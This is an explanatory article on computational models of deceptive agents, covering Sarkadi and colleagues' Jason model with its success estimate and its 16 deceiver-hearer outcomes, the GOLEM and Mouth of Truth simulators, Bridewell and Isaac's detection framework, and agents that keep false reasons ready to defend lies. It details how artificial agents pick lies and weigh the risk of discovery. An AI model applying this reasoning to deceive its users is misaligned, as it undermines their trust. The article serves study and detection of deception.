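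As a result, the model excludes some common forms of deception. A dealer might reassure a customer who already wrongly believes the BMW is a good buy, or talk a customer out of a correct belief that it is a bad one. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted both as deception in a 1977 definition that Sarkadi quotes.

The remaining precondition is that the deceiver has a theory of the hearer's mind. The researchers argue that without one, the deceiver could produce the false belief only by accident, which would not be deception. They also say that the deceiver must know what the hearer knows and be able to reason as the hearer does. The rest of the model requires less, since it allows the deceiver to have limited confidence in its theory of the hearer's mind.

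### Trying out each answer

The deceiver makes its choice with two algorithms. The smaller one, Simulate ToM (for theory of mind), tests a single answer. It adds the answer to the deceiver's model of the hearer and checks whether the wanted conclusion follows:

$$\mathit{ToM} \cup \{\text{answer}\} \models \text{conclusion}$$

Here $\mathit{ToM}$ stands for the beliefs and inferences that the deceiver attributes to the hearer, and the symbol $\models$ means that whatever is on its left logically implies what is on its right. The larger algorithm, Pars Pro Toto, runs this test on every available answer. In plain words, it goes as follows:

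```
choice = none
for each possible answer:
    if the modelled hearer would reach the wanted conclusion:
        estimate the chance of success
        if the estimate is at least the threshold:
            choice = this answer
if choice is still none:
    choice = a random answer that does not lead to the conclusion
```

In the BMW example, the dealer wants to sell a car that it considers neither safe nor worth buying, and it expects a buyer who believes the car is safe to infer that it is worth buying. The dealer can say that the BMW is safe or that it is not.

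Suppose the dealer tries the truth first. It adds "the BMW is not safe" to its model of the buyer and finds nothing that leads to a purchase, so it concludes that the buyer would not decide to buy and discards the answer. When it adds "the BMW is safe" instead, the stored inference applies and the modelled buyer decides to buy. This answer would produce the belief the dealer wants, so the dealer then estimates whether it would work on the real buyer.

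In one of Sarkadi and colleagues' two step-by-step versions, the dealer goes further and concludes that the truthful answer would make the buyer believe it should *not* buy the car. That does not follow, since the buyer may have other reasons to buy an unsafe car. The error does not change the dealer's choice here, because the dealer discards the truthful answer either way, but it would matter to a deceiver who wanted to put the buyer off.

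The simulation always assumes that the hearer believes the answer. The dealer does not model what a suspicious buyer would conclude from hearing that the car is safe, so possible disbelief affects its choice only through the estimate of success.

If several answers pass both tests, the algorithm keeps the last one it tried, since each new success overwrites the one before. Suppose the dealer could also truthfully mention the BMW's new brakes, and the buyer would infer from these that the car is safe. Both the lie and the misleading truth would then lead to a purchase, and the dealer would choose whichever came later in its list. Comparing the two answers' estimates would not help, because the dealer calculates the estimate from facts about itself and the buyer, not from the answer, so an absurd lie gets the same estimate as a plausible one.

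### Estimating the chance of success

The estimate combines three numbers between 0 and 1. Trust, α, is how far the hearer trusts the information the deceiver provides. Skill, β, is how well the deceiver reads that trust. Confidence, γ, is how sure the deceiver is of its model of the hearer. Sarkadi and colleagues multiply the first two to get the deceiver's estimate of the hearer's trust, and then multiply the result by the third:

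$$\theta = \alpha \times \beta \times \gamma$$

In this model, each deceiver also has a profile that sets the threshold. A reckless deceiver goes ahead if θ is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if θ is at least 0.75.

In the first worked case, a cautious deceiver has skill and confidence values of 0.8, but the hearer's trust is only 0.4. The deceiver simulates the hearer, finds that a lie would produce the desired conclusion, and plans to lie. It then calculates 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256, which is far below its threshold, and changes its planned answer to the truth. A reckless deceiver with the same values would have lied, because 0.256 is just above its lower threshold. If its skill had been 0.78, the estimate would have been 0.2496, and it too would have told the truth.

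In the BMW sale, all three values are 0.8, so their product is 0.512. The dealer is reckless, so it tells the buyer that the BMW is safe. The buyer trusts the dealer enough to believe this and concludes that it should buy the car. A cautious dealer would admit that the BMW is unsafe, even though the buyer is quite trusting and the dealer is good at reading people. The table compares these cases with two in which the values are higher.

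| Case | α | β | γ | θ | Reckless deceiver | Cautious deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worked case | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.256 | Deceives | Stays honest |
| BMW sale | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 | Deceives | Stays honest |
| All values at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | Deceives | Stays honest |
| All values at 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.754 | Deceives | Deceives |

If the three values are equal, a cautious deceiver needs each of them to be about 0.91, the cube root of 0.75, while a reckless one needs only about 0.63. Since no value exceeds 1, the product is never larger than the smallest value, so a cautious deceiver will not lie to anyone whose trust is below 0.75, however skilled and confident the deceiver is.

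Sarkadi and colleagues describe the cautious deceiver as one that thinks honesty wiser than attempting deception and being caught. Their model has no cost of being caught, however, and no reward for succeeding. One way to interpret the thresholds is to ask which costs and rewards would justify them. Suppose a successful lie gains the deceiver $G$ compared with an honest answer, and a failed one loses it $L$. If θ is the true chance of success, lying pays on average when

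$$\theta G > (1-\theta)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \theta > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

A threshold of 0.75 then suits a deceiver that would lose three times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, and a threshold of 0.25 suits one that would gain three times as much as it would lose. A deceiver in the model applies the same threshold to every lie, whereas a person may be more careful about lying in court than at a party.

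### What the estimate leaves out

Multiplying the three values makes sense if each is the probability of something that must happen for the lie to work, and if these events are independent. It is doubtful that the formula meets either condition.

A lie can succeed even if the deceiver can't read the hearer's trust. Suppose a buyer trusts the dealer completely and the dealer's model of the buyer is exactly right, so that α and γ are both 1. The lie will work however badly the dealer reads people, but with a β of 0.5 the dealer puts its chance of success at only 0.5. Poor skill should make the estimate sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In this formula it can only lower the estimate, so a deceiver never overestimates a hearer's trust, even though that is an obvious mistake for a bad liar to make.

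Independence is also unlikely. A dealer who has sold cars to the same family for years probably has their trust, reads them well and knows how they think. If three conditions each hold with a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three hold can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on how closely they are connected. The figure of 0.512 is correct only if they are independent. At the top of the range, even a cautious dealer would lie about the BMW. In the first worked case, the range runs from 0 to 0.4, so a reckless deceiver's decision also depends on whether the conditions are independent. Sarkadi and colleagues call their quantities conditional probabilities, which could account for such connections, but their calculations just multiply the three values.

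They also don't explain how to compute the values. They say that doing so would change the focus of their paper, and refer readers to Jennifer Golbeck's *Computing with Social Trust* (2008). Invented values are enough for their stated aim, which was to show that deception can be modelled once some degree of trust, skill and uncertainty is given. But the 0.8s in the BMW sale are therefore stipulated, and nobody has checked the resulting 0.512 against how often such a lie succeeds.

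Within the model, the figure would not match the success rate, because the hearer's decision involves no chance. The hearer accepts an answer whenever its trust reaches its own threshold and otherwise rejects it. The BMW buyer's trust is high enough, so the dealer would succeed every time the sale was repeated with the same values. Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge that the deceiver's estimate may be imprecise because of the hearer's profile and actual trust. It is safer to treat θ as a score, which rises when conditions favour the deceiver, than as a probability.

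### The same choice as rules for a Jason agent

To implement the model in Jason, Sarkadi and colleagues wrote two rules for answering a question, ASK1 and ASK2. Suppose another agent asks whether some statement ψ is true, and let ϕ be a further conclusion. ASK1 applies if all of the following hold:

- The deceiver's model of the asker contains the inference from ψ to ϕ.
- According to the model, the asker believes neither ψ nor its opposite.
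- Adding a belief in ψ to the model makes a belief in ϕ follow.
- A function called `Conf()`, which stands for the comparison of the deceiver's prospects with its profile, returns true.

The deceiver then replies that ψ is true. ASK2 has the same conditions except that `Conf()` returns false. In that case, the deceiver answers honestly, even if it must say that it does not know.

ASK1 sets no condition on the deceiver's own beliefs, so it also covers honest persuasion, such as when the dealer truthfully calls the Ford safe. If `Conf()` returned false, that dealer would give the same answer under ASK2. An observer who saw only that the agent had used ASK1 could not tell whether it was deceiving anyone.

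The printed conditions also omit the deceiver's goal. Sarkadi and colleagues explain ϕ as the belief that the deceiver wants the asker to reach, but the rule as written accepts any conclusion that the asker would draw. Suppose the buyer asks whether the BMW is fast, and the dealer knows that the buyer takes fast cars to be expensive to insure. The dealer has no wish to make the buyer worry about insurance, yet the rule would have it say that the car is fast even if it believes the car is slow. A programmer could prevent this inside `Conf()`, but it would be clearer to write the goal into ASK1, alongside the missing condition that the agent rejects the conclusion:

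$$D_{ag}(B_{sid}(\varphi)) \quad\text{and}\quad B_{ag}(\neg\varphi)$$

The first formula means that the agent wants the asker (`sid`, the sender of the question) to believe ϕ, and the second means that the agent believes ϕ is false.

ASK1 also never lets the deceiver lie by saying no. If the buyer asks whether the BMW has a cracked frame, a dealer that knows it does needs to deny it, but ASK1 only allows the dealer to confirm the statement in the question. The dealer can lie only if the buyer happens to ask whether the frame is sound. Pars Pro Toto avoids this problem because it searches all the available answers and would find the denial.

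The algorithm and the rules also differ when a deceiver's estimate is too low. Under ASK2 the deceiver tells the truth, while under Pars Pro Toto it picks at random from the answers that would not lead to the wanted conclusion, whether or not they are true. This makes no difference in the researchers' example, because the dealer has only two answers and the other one happens to be true. It matters once the dealer can also say that it doesn't know, a reply that ASK2 already includes. In the table, the buyer asks whether the BMW is safe and would buy it if it were, and the dealer wants the sale although it believes the car is not worth buying.

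| Dealer's view of the BMW's safety | Estimate θ | Answer under Pars Pro Toto | Answer under ASK1 or ASK2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not safe | High enough | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Not safe | Too low | "Not safe" or "I don't know", at random | "Not safe" |
| No view | Too low | "Not safe" or "I don't know", at random | "I don't know" |
| Safe, but the gearbox is failing | High enough | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Safe, but the gearbox is failing | Too low | "Not safe" or "I don't know", at random | "Safe" |

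In the second row, a dealer following Pars Pro Toto may falsely claim not to know, although Sarkadi and colleagues say a cautious deceiver prefers honesty. In the third, the dealer may bullshit about something it has no view on.

The failing gearbox causes trouble for both versions. The car is safe, so the dealer can mislead the buyer into a bad purchase by truthfully saying so. If the dealer judges this too risky, Pars Pro Toto makes it tell a lie that works against its own goal. ASK2 makes it say truthfully that the car is safe, the same answer it would have given to deceive, and the buyer may well buy the car as a result. To answer without lying or misleading the buyer, the dealer would have to mention the gearbox, which the buyer did not ask about.

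## The hearer's doubt, detection and unintended deception

Once the dealer has answered, the sale depends on whether the buyer believes the answer. In the 2019 model, a buyer that distrusts the dealer adopts the opposite of what it hears. So even when the dealer decides not to lie and answers honestly, the buyer can end up with the false belief the dealer wanted it to have.

### What the hearer does with an answer

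The hearer runs an algorithm that Sarkadi and colleagues call Totum Ex Parte, after the process by which people work out a whole meaning from its parts. In plain words, for a question about some statement `p`, it goes as follows:

```
if the speaker seems to know whether p is true:
    ask whether p is true
receive an answer
if trust in the speaker is high enough:
    believe the answer
otherwise:
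    believe the opposite of the answer
if the hearer now believes p:
    draw any conclusion that follows with p but not without it
```

The trust a hearer requires depends on its profile. A credulous hearer accepts an answer if its trust, α, is at least 0.25, and a sceptical hearer only if α is at least 0.75. Deceivers use the same two thresholds but compare them with θ, the product of trust, skill and confidence. θ can never exceed α.

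The Jason version has two rules for handling an answer. If the function `Trust()` returns true, RESPONSE1 adds the answer to the hearer's belief base with the speaker's name as its source. If it returns false, RESPONSE2 adds the opposite of the answer, also with the speaker as its source. A buyer that distrusts the claim "the BMW is safe" therefore stores `~safe(bmw)[source(dealer)]`, as if the dealer had called the car unsafe. The buyer can infer from the source tag that the dealer believes the car is unsafe, which is correct if the dealer lied. But these rules don't record what the dealer actually said, so the buyer can't return to the original claim after learning that the dealer is honest.

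Reversing an answer works only if the question has exactly two possible answers. The deceiver in this model may also reply that it does not know. The opposite of that reply is that it does know, so the buyer learns nothing about the car. If the buyer asked which of three cars was safest, no single answer would be the opposite of "the Ford".

The sceptical threshold of 0.75 is also too high for a hearer that reverses answers. Let α be the probability the hearer assigns to the answer being true. If α is 0.7, a sceptical hearer rejects a statement it considers 70% likely and adopts the opposite, which it considers 30% likely. A threshold of 0.75 makes sense for deciding when to believe someone, but a hearer should believe the opposite only when α is below 0.5.

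### The sixteen combinations

Sarkadi and colleagues worked through every pairing of deceiver and hearer profiles, with trust and estimated success above or below the relevant thresholds. The table collects their 16 combinations, using the BMW example. The dealer believes that the car is neither safe nor worth buying. If the buyer comes to believe that the car is safe, they will decide to buy it.

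| Deceiver | Hearer | Trust α | Estimate θ | Dealer says | Buyer believes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | Below 0.75 | Below 0.75 | Not safe | Safe | Unintended deception |
| Cautious | Sceptical | Below 0.75 | 0.75 or more | – | – | Impossible |
| Cautious | Sceptical | 0.75 or more | Below 0.75 | Not safe | Not safe | Honest exchange |
| Cautious | Sceptical | 0.75 or more | 0.75 or more | Safe | Safe | Successful deception |
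| Cautious | Credulous | Below 0.25 | Below 0.75 | Not safe | Safe | Unintended deception |
| Cautious | Credulous | Below 0.25 | 0.75 or more | – | – | Impossible |
| Cautious | Credulous | 0.25 or more | Below 0.75 | Not safe | Not safe | Honest exchange |
| Cautious | Credulous | 0.25 or more | 0.75 or more | Safe | Safe | Successful deception |
| Reckless | Sceptical | Below 0.75 | Below 0.25 | Not safe | Safe | Unintended deception |
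| Reckless | Sceptical | Below 0.75 | 0.25 or more | Safe | Not safe | Failed deception |
| Reckless | Sceptical | 0.75 or more | Below 0.25 | Not safe | Not safe | Honest exchange |
| Reckless | Sceptical | 0.75 or more | 0.25 or more | Safe | Safe | Successful deception |
| Reckless | Credulous | Below 0.25 | Below 0.25 | Not safe | Safe | Unintended deception |
| Reckless | Credulous | Below 0.25 | 0.25 or more | – | – | Impossible |
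| Reckless | Credulous | 0.25 or more | Below 0.25 | Not safe | Not safe | Honest exchange |
| Reckless | Credulous | 0.25 or more | 0.25 or more | Safe | Safe | Successful deception |

Three combinations are impossible because they would require θ to be greater than α. Of the other 13, four are successful deceptions, four are honest exchanges, one is a failed deception, and four are cases in which an honest answer leaves the buyer with the false belief.

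Lies rarely fail in this model because the deceiver's estimate of the hearer's trust, θ, is never higher than the hearer's actual trust, α. A deceiver lies only if θ reaches its own threshold, so α must reach that threshold too. The lie can then fail only if the hearer's threshold is higher than the deceiver's, as when a reckless deceiver meets a sceptical hearer.

### How an honest answer sells the car

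The step-by-step run that Sarkadi and colleagues print is one of the unintended cases. The deceiver is the cautious one that gave up its lie because it put the chance of success at only 0.256, and the hearer is sceptical, with a trust of 0.4. With the BMW in place of their abstract symbols, it runs like this:

1. The buyer asks whether the BMW is safe.
2. The dealer decides against lying and says that the BMW is not safe.
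3. The buyer provisionally believes this, then checks its trust. Since 0.4 is below its threshold of 0.75, it replaces the belief with its opposite, that the BMW is safe.
4. The buyer holds that a safe car is worth buying, so it decides to buy the BMW.

The buyer has bought a car because a dealer it distrusts told it that the car was dangerous. Few real customers would do this. When a dealer admits a fault that could lose it the sale, the admission is more believable than praise, because the dealer has nothing obvious to gain by inventing the fault. The modelled buyer can't reason this way because it represents only that the dealer knows the answer, not what the dealer wants.

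### Does scepticism harm the hearer?

Sarkadi and colleagues call unintended deception their most significant result. They conclude that sceptical attitudes can be detrimental and that sceptics may give deceivers a free reward. Their discussion concentrates on the two cases with a sceptical hearer, but the table contains two more in which a credulous hearer with trust below 0.25 makes the same mistake. All four occur because a distrustful hearer believes the opposite of what it is told, and none would occur if the hearer suspended judgement instead.

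The number of combinations does not show how often each outcome would happen. For a rough comparison, suppose that trust, skill and confidence are independent of one another and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The assumption is arbitrary, but it gives these chances that the buyer ends up wrongly believing the BMW is safe:

| Deceiver and hearer | If a distrustful hearer believes the opposite | If it suspends judgement |
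|---|---|---|
| Cautious, credulous | 25% | 0.3% |
| Cautious, sceptical | 75% | 0.3% |
| Reckless, credulous | 41% | 16% |
| Reckless, sceptical | 76% | 9% |

Under the model's own rule, scepticism makes the buyer much worse off. If the buyer instead suspends judgement on answers it distrusts, scepticism makes no difference against a cautious dealer and cuts the risk from a reckless one by almost half. However, the buyer then learns nothing from honest answers it distrusts, and it misses the 7% of meetings with a reckless dealer in which the model's rule would have led a sceptical buyer to the truth by reversing a lie.

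Reversal does especially badly against a cautious dealer. Such a dealer never lies to anyone whose trust is below 0.75, so every answer that a sceptical buyer rejects is true.

Believing the opposite is a mistake even against a dealer who lies often, as long as the dealer only ever lies to make a sale. Let $s$ be the probability, before the buyer asks, that the car is safe, and let $q$ be the probability that the dealer calls an unsafe car safe. If the dealer always calls a safe car safe, then after hearing "safe" the buyer should put the probability that it is safe at

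$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,q}$$

This is never lower than $s$. In the worst case, the dealer calls every car safe ($q = 1$), and the answer gives the buyer no reason to change its belief. Since this dealer never calls a safe car unsafe, the buyer should believe the dealer when it says a car is not safe.

A hearer could also check the answer against other evidence. According to UIC College of Engineering's *Modeling deception*, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz of the University of Illinois Chicago is working on systems that weigh a message from another device together with their own observations.

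### Is it deception if nobody intended it?

Sarkadi and colleagues' main definition does not count this as deception, because it requires an *intention* to deceive. The cautious dealer wants the buyer to believe that the BMW is worth buying but has decided not to act on that desire, so in BDI terms it has the desire without the intention. One of the paper's preconditions also excludes the case, because it requires the false belief to result from an action the deceiver reasoned about deceptively.

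Their definition of *successful* deception is looser, requiring only that the hearer reaches a conclusion that the deceiver wants it to reach and believes to be false. The unintended cases meet this condition, but so would a case in which the buyer misread a road test and the dealer never spoke. The definition should also require that the deceiver caused the belief on purpose. The four cases would then count as misplaced distrust, which describes the buyer's error more accurately.

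A deceiver could produce the same result deliberately. Sarkadi noted in 2018 that a deceiver can tell the truth to someone who thinks it is a liar and so get them to believe the opposite. The dealer in the 2019 model can't plan this, since its simulation assumes the buyer believes every answer. Sarkadi and colleagues say the dealer would need a deeper theory of mind.

### A physician who becomes suspicious

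Sarkadi and colleagues left it to future work to have the hearer detect deception by simulating the speaker. Bridewell and Isaac had already sketched a hearer that does something similar in *Recognizing Deception* (2011). In their example, a patient in an emergency department complains of a terrible headache, says he is allergic to Tylenol, and adds that Vicodin helped last time. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and Vicodin combines acetaminophen with a narcotic, so someone allergic to Tylenol should react to Vicodin too.

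The framework gives each agent separate stores for beliefs, goals and intentions, and places models of other agents inside them. A naive physician adds the patient's statements to her own beliefs, while a sceptical one records them as things the patient *wants her to believe*. The sceptical physician can then reason from the statements inside this nested model, without believing them herself, and see that a physician who believed the patient would prescribe Vicodin.

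Bridewell and Isaac thought that most people fall between these extremes, trusting others until something makes them suspicious. Their physician changes her attitude in the following steps:

1. She believes the patient and forms the intention to give him Vicodin.
2. She infers that he must be allergic to Vicodin too, which contradicts his claim that it helped.
3. She looks for an ulterior motive and finds one, since Vicodin could relieve his pain but could also intoxicate him.
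4. She moves his claims, and the intention that rested on them, out of her own stores and into the nested model.
5. She concludes that he is seeking drugs and decides to recommend a rehabilitation clinic.

She sets the claims aside without believing their opposites, so she does not conclude that the patient has no headache. Bridewell told Gizmodo in 2017 that people typically treat information this way: they suspend judgment and evaluate it by its source, context and content.

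The contradiction alone doesn't make the physician suspicious. In another version, the patient claims an allergy to Advil and asks for Motrin. Both are ibuprofen, so he contradicts himself in the same way, but neither is a narcotic and she can attribute the mistake to confusion. The Vicodin patient, however, may be just as confused. Many people do not know what is in their painkillers, and an honest patient who didn't know would say exactly the same thing. The request for a narcotic suggests a possible motive for lying, but it is weak evidence that this patient has that motive.

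A careful drug seeker would also go undetected. If he claimed an allergy to ibuprofen before asking for Vicodin, there would be no contradiction, and the physician would still believe him. Bridewell and Isaac had not yet implemented the framework, so there are no figures for how often it would make either error.

In Münchausen by proxy, a caretaker invents or causes a child's illness, typically for psychological reasons that doctors struggle to identify. The physician finds that her examination contradicts the caretaker's account, so she moves the account into the nested model. When the caretaker keeps demanding tests that the child doesn't need, the physician can recognise the condition and infer from it that the caretaker has been deceiving her. With the drug seeker, by contrast, she recognises the deception before she reaches the diagnosis.

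### Motives and beliefs

In later work, the same two researchers treated the speaker's motive and the speaker's belief as separate questions. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, give the example of two colleagues, Jones and Pratt, discussing a promotion. Jones believes that Smith earned it on merit, and Pratt says that Smith got it by flattering the boss. What Jones should do next depends on why Pratt said this. Leaving out some special cases, the possibilities are:

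| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | Pratt has an ulterior motive | Pratt has no ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|
| Smith earned the promotion | Lying | Misspeaking |
| Pratt has no view | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| Smith did not earn it | Paltering | False belief |

Paltering means misleading someone with a true statement, like the estate agent's remark about the shining floor. It fits awkwardly into the table, which has room for only one statement. Pratt would be paltering if he truthfully said that Smith flatters the boss, intending to suggest that this explains the promotion, although he knew that it didn't. He would believe what he said and reject what he implied, so Jones would have to keep track of two statements.

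The researchers presume that every speaker has the goal of saying only what it believes, and they define an ulterior motive as any goal that overrides this one. They do not require an intention to deceive, because people also lie for other reasons. The definition can therefore cover bullshit, where the speaker may only want to seem well informed. But it also covers people who mislead nobody. A patient who is in severe pain, and who would have lied to get Vicodin if necessary, has an ulterior motive even if everything he says is true.

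In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac summarise their 2017 book chapter, *White Lies on Silver Tongues*. They argue that, besides a theory of mind, a detector needs to represent the norms people normally follow when they speak, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant, and the goals that can outrank those norms. A friend who praises someone's terrible singing puts one ordinary norm, politeness, above another, truthfulness. A used-car salesman deceives in the full sense when he puts the goal of selling the car above being truthful.

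The hearer has to infer this ranking from behaviour. Wanting to sell cars is weak evidence, since honest dealers want that too. The best evidence comes from occasions when the truth would lose the dealer a sale, but even this can mislead. The cautious dealer admitted that the BMW was unsafe only after estimating that a lie would probably fail, and it would lie to the same buyer if it put its chance of success at 0.75 or more. A buyer that watched the admission could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that this dealer puts honesty first.

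## Earlier simulators that weigh one lie against another

A speaker who puts a sale ahead of the truth still has to choose which lie to tell. The 2019 model is little help in making that choice because its estimate of success is the same for every lie. In an older design, from 1998, an agent's choice of lie depended on how willing the other agents were to help it. Another, from 2003, used probabilities to compare the effects of different messages on the hearer.

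### Blocks, help and lies about oneself

Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis presented the older design in *Deceiving in GOLEM* (1998), at a workshop in Minneapolis on deception, fraud and trust. GOLEM is a system for experiments on cooperation, set in the blocks world, a standard test problem in which programs plan how to stack blocks. According to *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013), the agents want to build different structures from the same blocks, so their goals conflict. An agent can move the blocks itself or ask another agent for help.

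The agents differ in what they can do and in their social attitudes to delegation (how readily they hand tasks to others) and adoption (how readily they help by taking on another agent's goals). For example, one agent may hand over all the work it can but help nobody, while another may work alone and help anyone who asks.

GOLEM agents can mislead each other about their abilities, goals and personalities, and about parts of the world the other cannot see. The examples in this table are invented to illustrate each kind of lie.

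| Subject of the lie | Example | What the liar gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "I can't lift the large block" | Another agent lifts it |
| Goals | "I'm not building with the red blocks" | A rival doesn't hurry to take them |
| Personality | "I never help anyone" | Other agents stop asking |
| The world | "There is nothing behind the wall" | The block behind the wall stays available |

For example, agent A might choose between such lies when it wants a tower with the large block at its base. A can lift the block but prefers to leave work to others. It believes that agent B helps only those who can't do a job themselves.

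1. A works out that B will refuse a plain request, because B thinks A can lift the block.
2. A tells B that it cannot lift the block, and asks for help.
3. B believes this and puts the block in place.
4. A builds the rest of the tower.

A would not have gained here by lying about its goals, because B objected to A's ability. If B instead helped anyone whose plans did not interfere with its own, A would do better to lie about what it was building. The best lie depends on B's reason for refusing, so A needs to know B's attitude to helping as well as what B believes about blocks.

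Falcone and Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, report that GOLEM agents deceive only as a means to other goals, when their plans or their social goals conflict. Agents can lie or bluff through their behaviour, and they can deceive passively by letting another agent keep a false belief. Unlike the later Jason researchers, GOLEM's designers also counted accidental deception, which happens because an agent doesn't know all the effects of its actions.

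According to Dias and colleagues, the agents can't lie about requests they have made or plan to make, because such lies would require reasoning about other agents' reasoning. For example, A could not win B's help by falsely claiming that a third agent had already refused.

Dias and colleagues also write that GOLEM did not base deception on an explicit model of other agents. This seems to conflict with Falcone and Firozabadi's report, in which a deceiver must have an image of the other agent's mind and reason about its capabilities, personality, goals and plans. Falcone helped design GOLEM, so his account probably deserves more weight. They may disagree only about how much an agent must represent before it has a theory of mind.

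Another talk at the workshop, by Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Andrew Jones, offered a formula for what a deceiver believes about its hearer. Agent $a$ acts deceitfully towards agent $b$ when

$$\neg B_a p \;\wedge\; E_a B_b E_a m \;\wedge\; B_a\big((E_a m) \Rightarrow_b p\big)$$

Here $B$ stands for "believes" and $E$ for "brings it about that". The formula means that $a$ does not believe $p$, that $a$ gets $b$ to believe that $a$ has sent the message $m$, and that $a$ believes $b$ will take this message as sufficient evidence for $p$. The last condition is specific to $b$, since another hearer might not trust $a$ and so would not conclude $p$. It also treats a message as either sufficient evidence for $b$ or not, so the formula cannot rank two messages that would both persuade $b$ to some degree.

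### Rain and a dry floor

*Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, 2003) uses probabilities instead. In its simulator, Mouth of Truth, a Sender tries to convince a Receiver that some fact is not true. The Receiver's beliefs form a belief network, a diagram in which each node is a statement and the links carry probabilities. When the probability of one statement changes, the probabilities of the statements linked to it change too.

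The Sender can therefore lie about something connected to the fact it cares about. In an example from Dias and colleagues, the Sender makes the Receiver less certain that it rained by claiming that the floor outside is dry.

De Rosis and colleagues name impact, plausibility, informativity and safety as considerations in choosing a message. In the ordinary sense of these terms, impact is how far a message would shift the Receiver's belief in the target fact, plausibility is how believable the Receiver would find it, informativity is how much it would tell the Receiver, and safety is how unlikely the Receiver is to discover the deception.

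The rain example shows how these considerations can conflict. The numbers are invented, and the calculation uses textbook probability instead of the simulator's own formulas. The Receiver thinks there is an 80% chance that it rained. It expects the floor to be dry 30% of the time after rain and 90% otherwise. It expects to see the neighbour's washing on the line 50% of the time after rain and 90% otherwise.

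Before hearing anything, the Receiver gives a dry floor a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. If it accepts that the floor is dry, its probability of rain falls to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.42} \approx 0.57$$

The same calculation for the other messages gives this table. Plausibility is the probability that the Receiver assigns to a message before hearing it.

| Message | Plausibility | Chance of rain if accepted | Impact |
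|---|---|---|---|
| "It did not rain" | 20% | 0% | 80 points |
| "The floor outside is dry" | 42% | 57% | 23 points |
| "The neighbour's washing is out" | 58% | 69% | 11 points |

The direct lie would have the largest effect but is the hardest to believe. If informativity means how surprising a message is, it also conflicts with plausibility, because the most informative messages are the ones the Receiver least expects.

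One way to combine the first two considerations is to multiply them, much as the 2019 model multiplies trust, skill and confidence. The product is the average effect of a message if the Receiver accepts it with a probability equal to its plausibility and otherwise ignores it. The direct lie then scores 16 points, the dry floor 9.6 and the washing 6.4.

The direct lie wins whatever numbers one chooses. Let $p$ be the Receiver's initial probability of rain, $a$ the probability that the message would be true if it had rained, and $b$ the probability that it would be true if it had not. Plausibility times impact then comes to

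$$p(1-p)(b-a)$$

For the direct lie, $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 0, so $b-a$ is as large as possible. A Sender that ranked messages only by this product would have no reason to prefer an indirect lie.

The risk of being caught can be that reason. If the Receiver later learns from a weather report that it rained, it will catch the direct lie, but the claim about the washing might still be true. The weather report wouldn't disprove the claim about the floor either, but a Receiver who is about to go outside could check it.

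All these figures depend on knowing the Receiver's probabilities. According to Dias and colleagues, the Sender acts as if the Receiver had the same beliefs and reasoning rules as itself. But it has to assume the Receiver has some doubt about the fact in question. If a Sender that is certain it rained attributed the same certainty to the Receiver, no claim about the floor would have any effect. The copied rules can also be wrong for a particular Receiver, such as one that knows the floor is under a roof and stays dry in any weather.

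De Rosis and colleagues applied the simulator to Turing's imitation game. In Turing's first version, a man tries to pass for a woman while a questioner exchanges written messages with him and a real woman. If asked about his hair, the man can say it is long, which is a lie about a connected fact, like the one about the floor. The woman may protest that she is the real woman, but Turing pointed out that this does not help her, since the man can say the same.

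The rain calculation treats an accepted message as a fact, and Turing's remark shows why this is a weakness. By that method, "I am the woman" would have more impact than any other answer. But both players would say it, so the questioner learns nothing from it, just as a buyer learns nothing from a dealer who calls every car safe.

### Lies that an agent has to defend

The Receiver in the rain example can only accept or ignore a message, but a real hearer can also ask for reasons. In *When is it okay to lie?*, Sklar, Parsons and Davies (2005) designed agents that could lie in such a conversation. They started from a dialogue system in which any agent may challenge an assertion and the speaker must then give supporting reasons. Agents in the original system could assert only what they had an acceptable argument for, meaning an argument they had no reason to doubt.

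To let an agent lie without abandoning the duty to give reasons, the researchers added a set of false beliefs called $J$. The agent does not believe the statements in $J$ but keeps them ready in case another agent challenges the lie. Agent $M$ may tell agent $U$ the lie $p$ if

$$(S,\neg p)\in\mathcal{S}(\Sigma_M\cup CS_U) \quad\text{and}\quad (S',p)\in\mathcal{S}(\Sigma_M\cup CS_U\cup J_M)$$

Here $\Sigma_M$ is what $M$ privately believes, $CS_U$ is what $U$ has publicly committed to in the conversation, and $\mathcal{S}$ selects the acceptable arguments from a set of statements. $S$ and $S'$ are the supporting reasons. In words, $M$ has an acceptable argument that $p$ is false, but could also argue acceptably for $p$ using the false beliefs.

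One example from Sklar and colleagues is a car buyer who understates what she can pay. She might be able to afford $20,000 but tell the dealer that her limit is $15,000. Her set $J$ might contain the false statement that the bank refused her a larger loan, which she cites if the dealer challenges her limit. If he challenges that statement too, she needs another false reason. The researchers warn that a single lie can lead to a cascade of false commitments in this way. The buyer could also put the limit itself into $J$ and offer no further reason, which they call a barefaced lie.

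The agent keeps a separate $J$ for each hearer to remember which lies it told to whom. It adds a lie to the set when it tells the lie and removes it when it takes the lie back. The buyer may prefer to tell two dealers the same false limit, because they may compare what she told them. The researchers' other main example needs a retraction. A teacher gives a wrong answer on purpose, a student objects, the teacher challenges the student to explain, and the teacher then admits the answer was wrong.

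Sklar and colleagues did not create a message type called `lie`, because the receiver can see each message's label and the label would reveal the lie. Instead, an agent lies by making an ordinary `assert` under different private conditions. The researchers distinguish direct lies, which the speaker believes are false, from indirect lies, where the speaker disbelieves at least one of the supporting reasons. For example, a dealer tells an indirect lie by saying that a safe car is safe because it has new brakes, when it doesn't have them.

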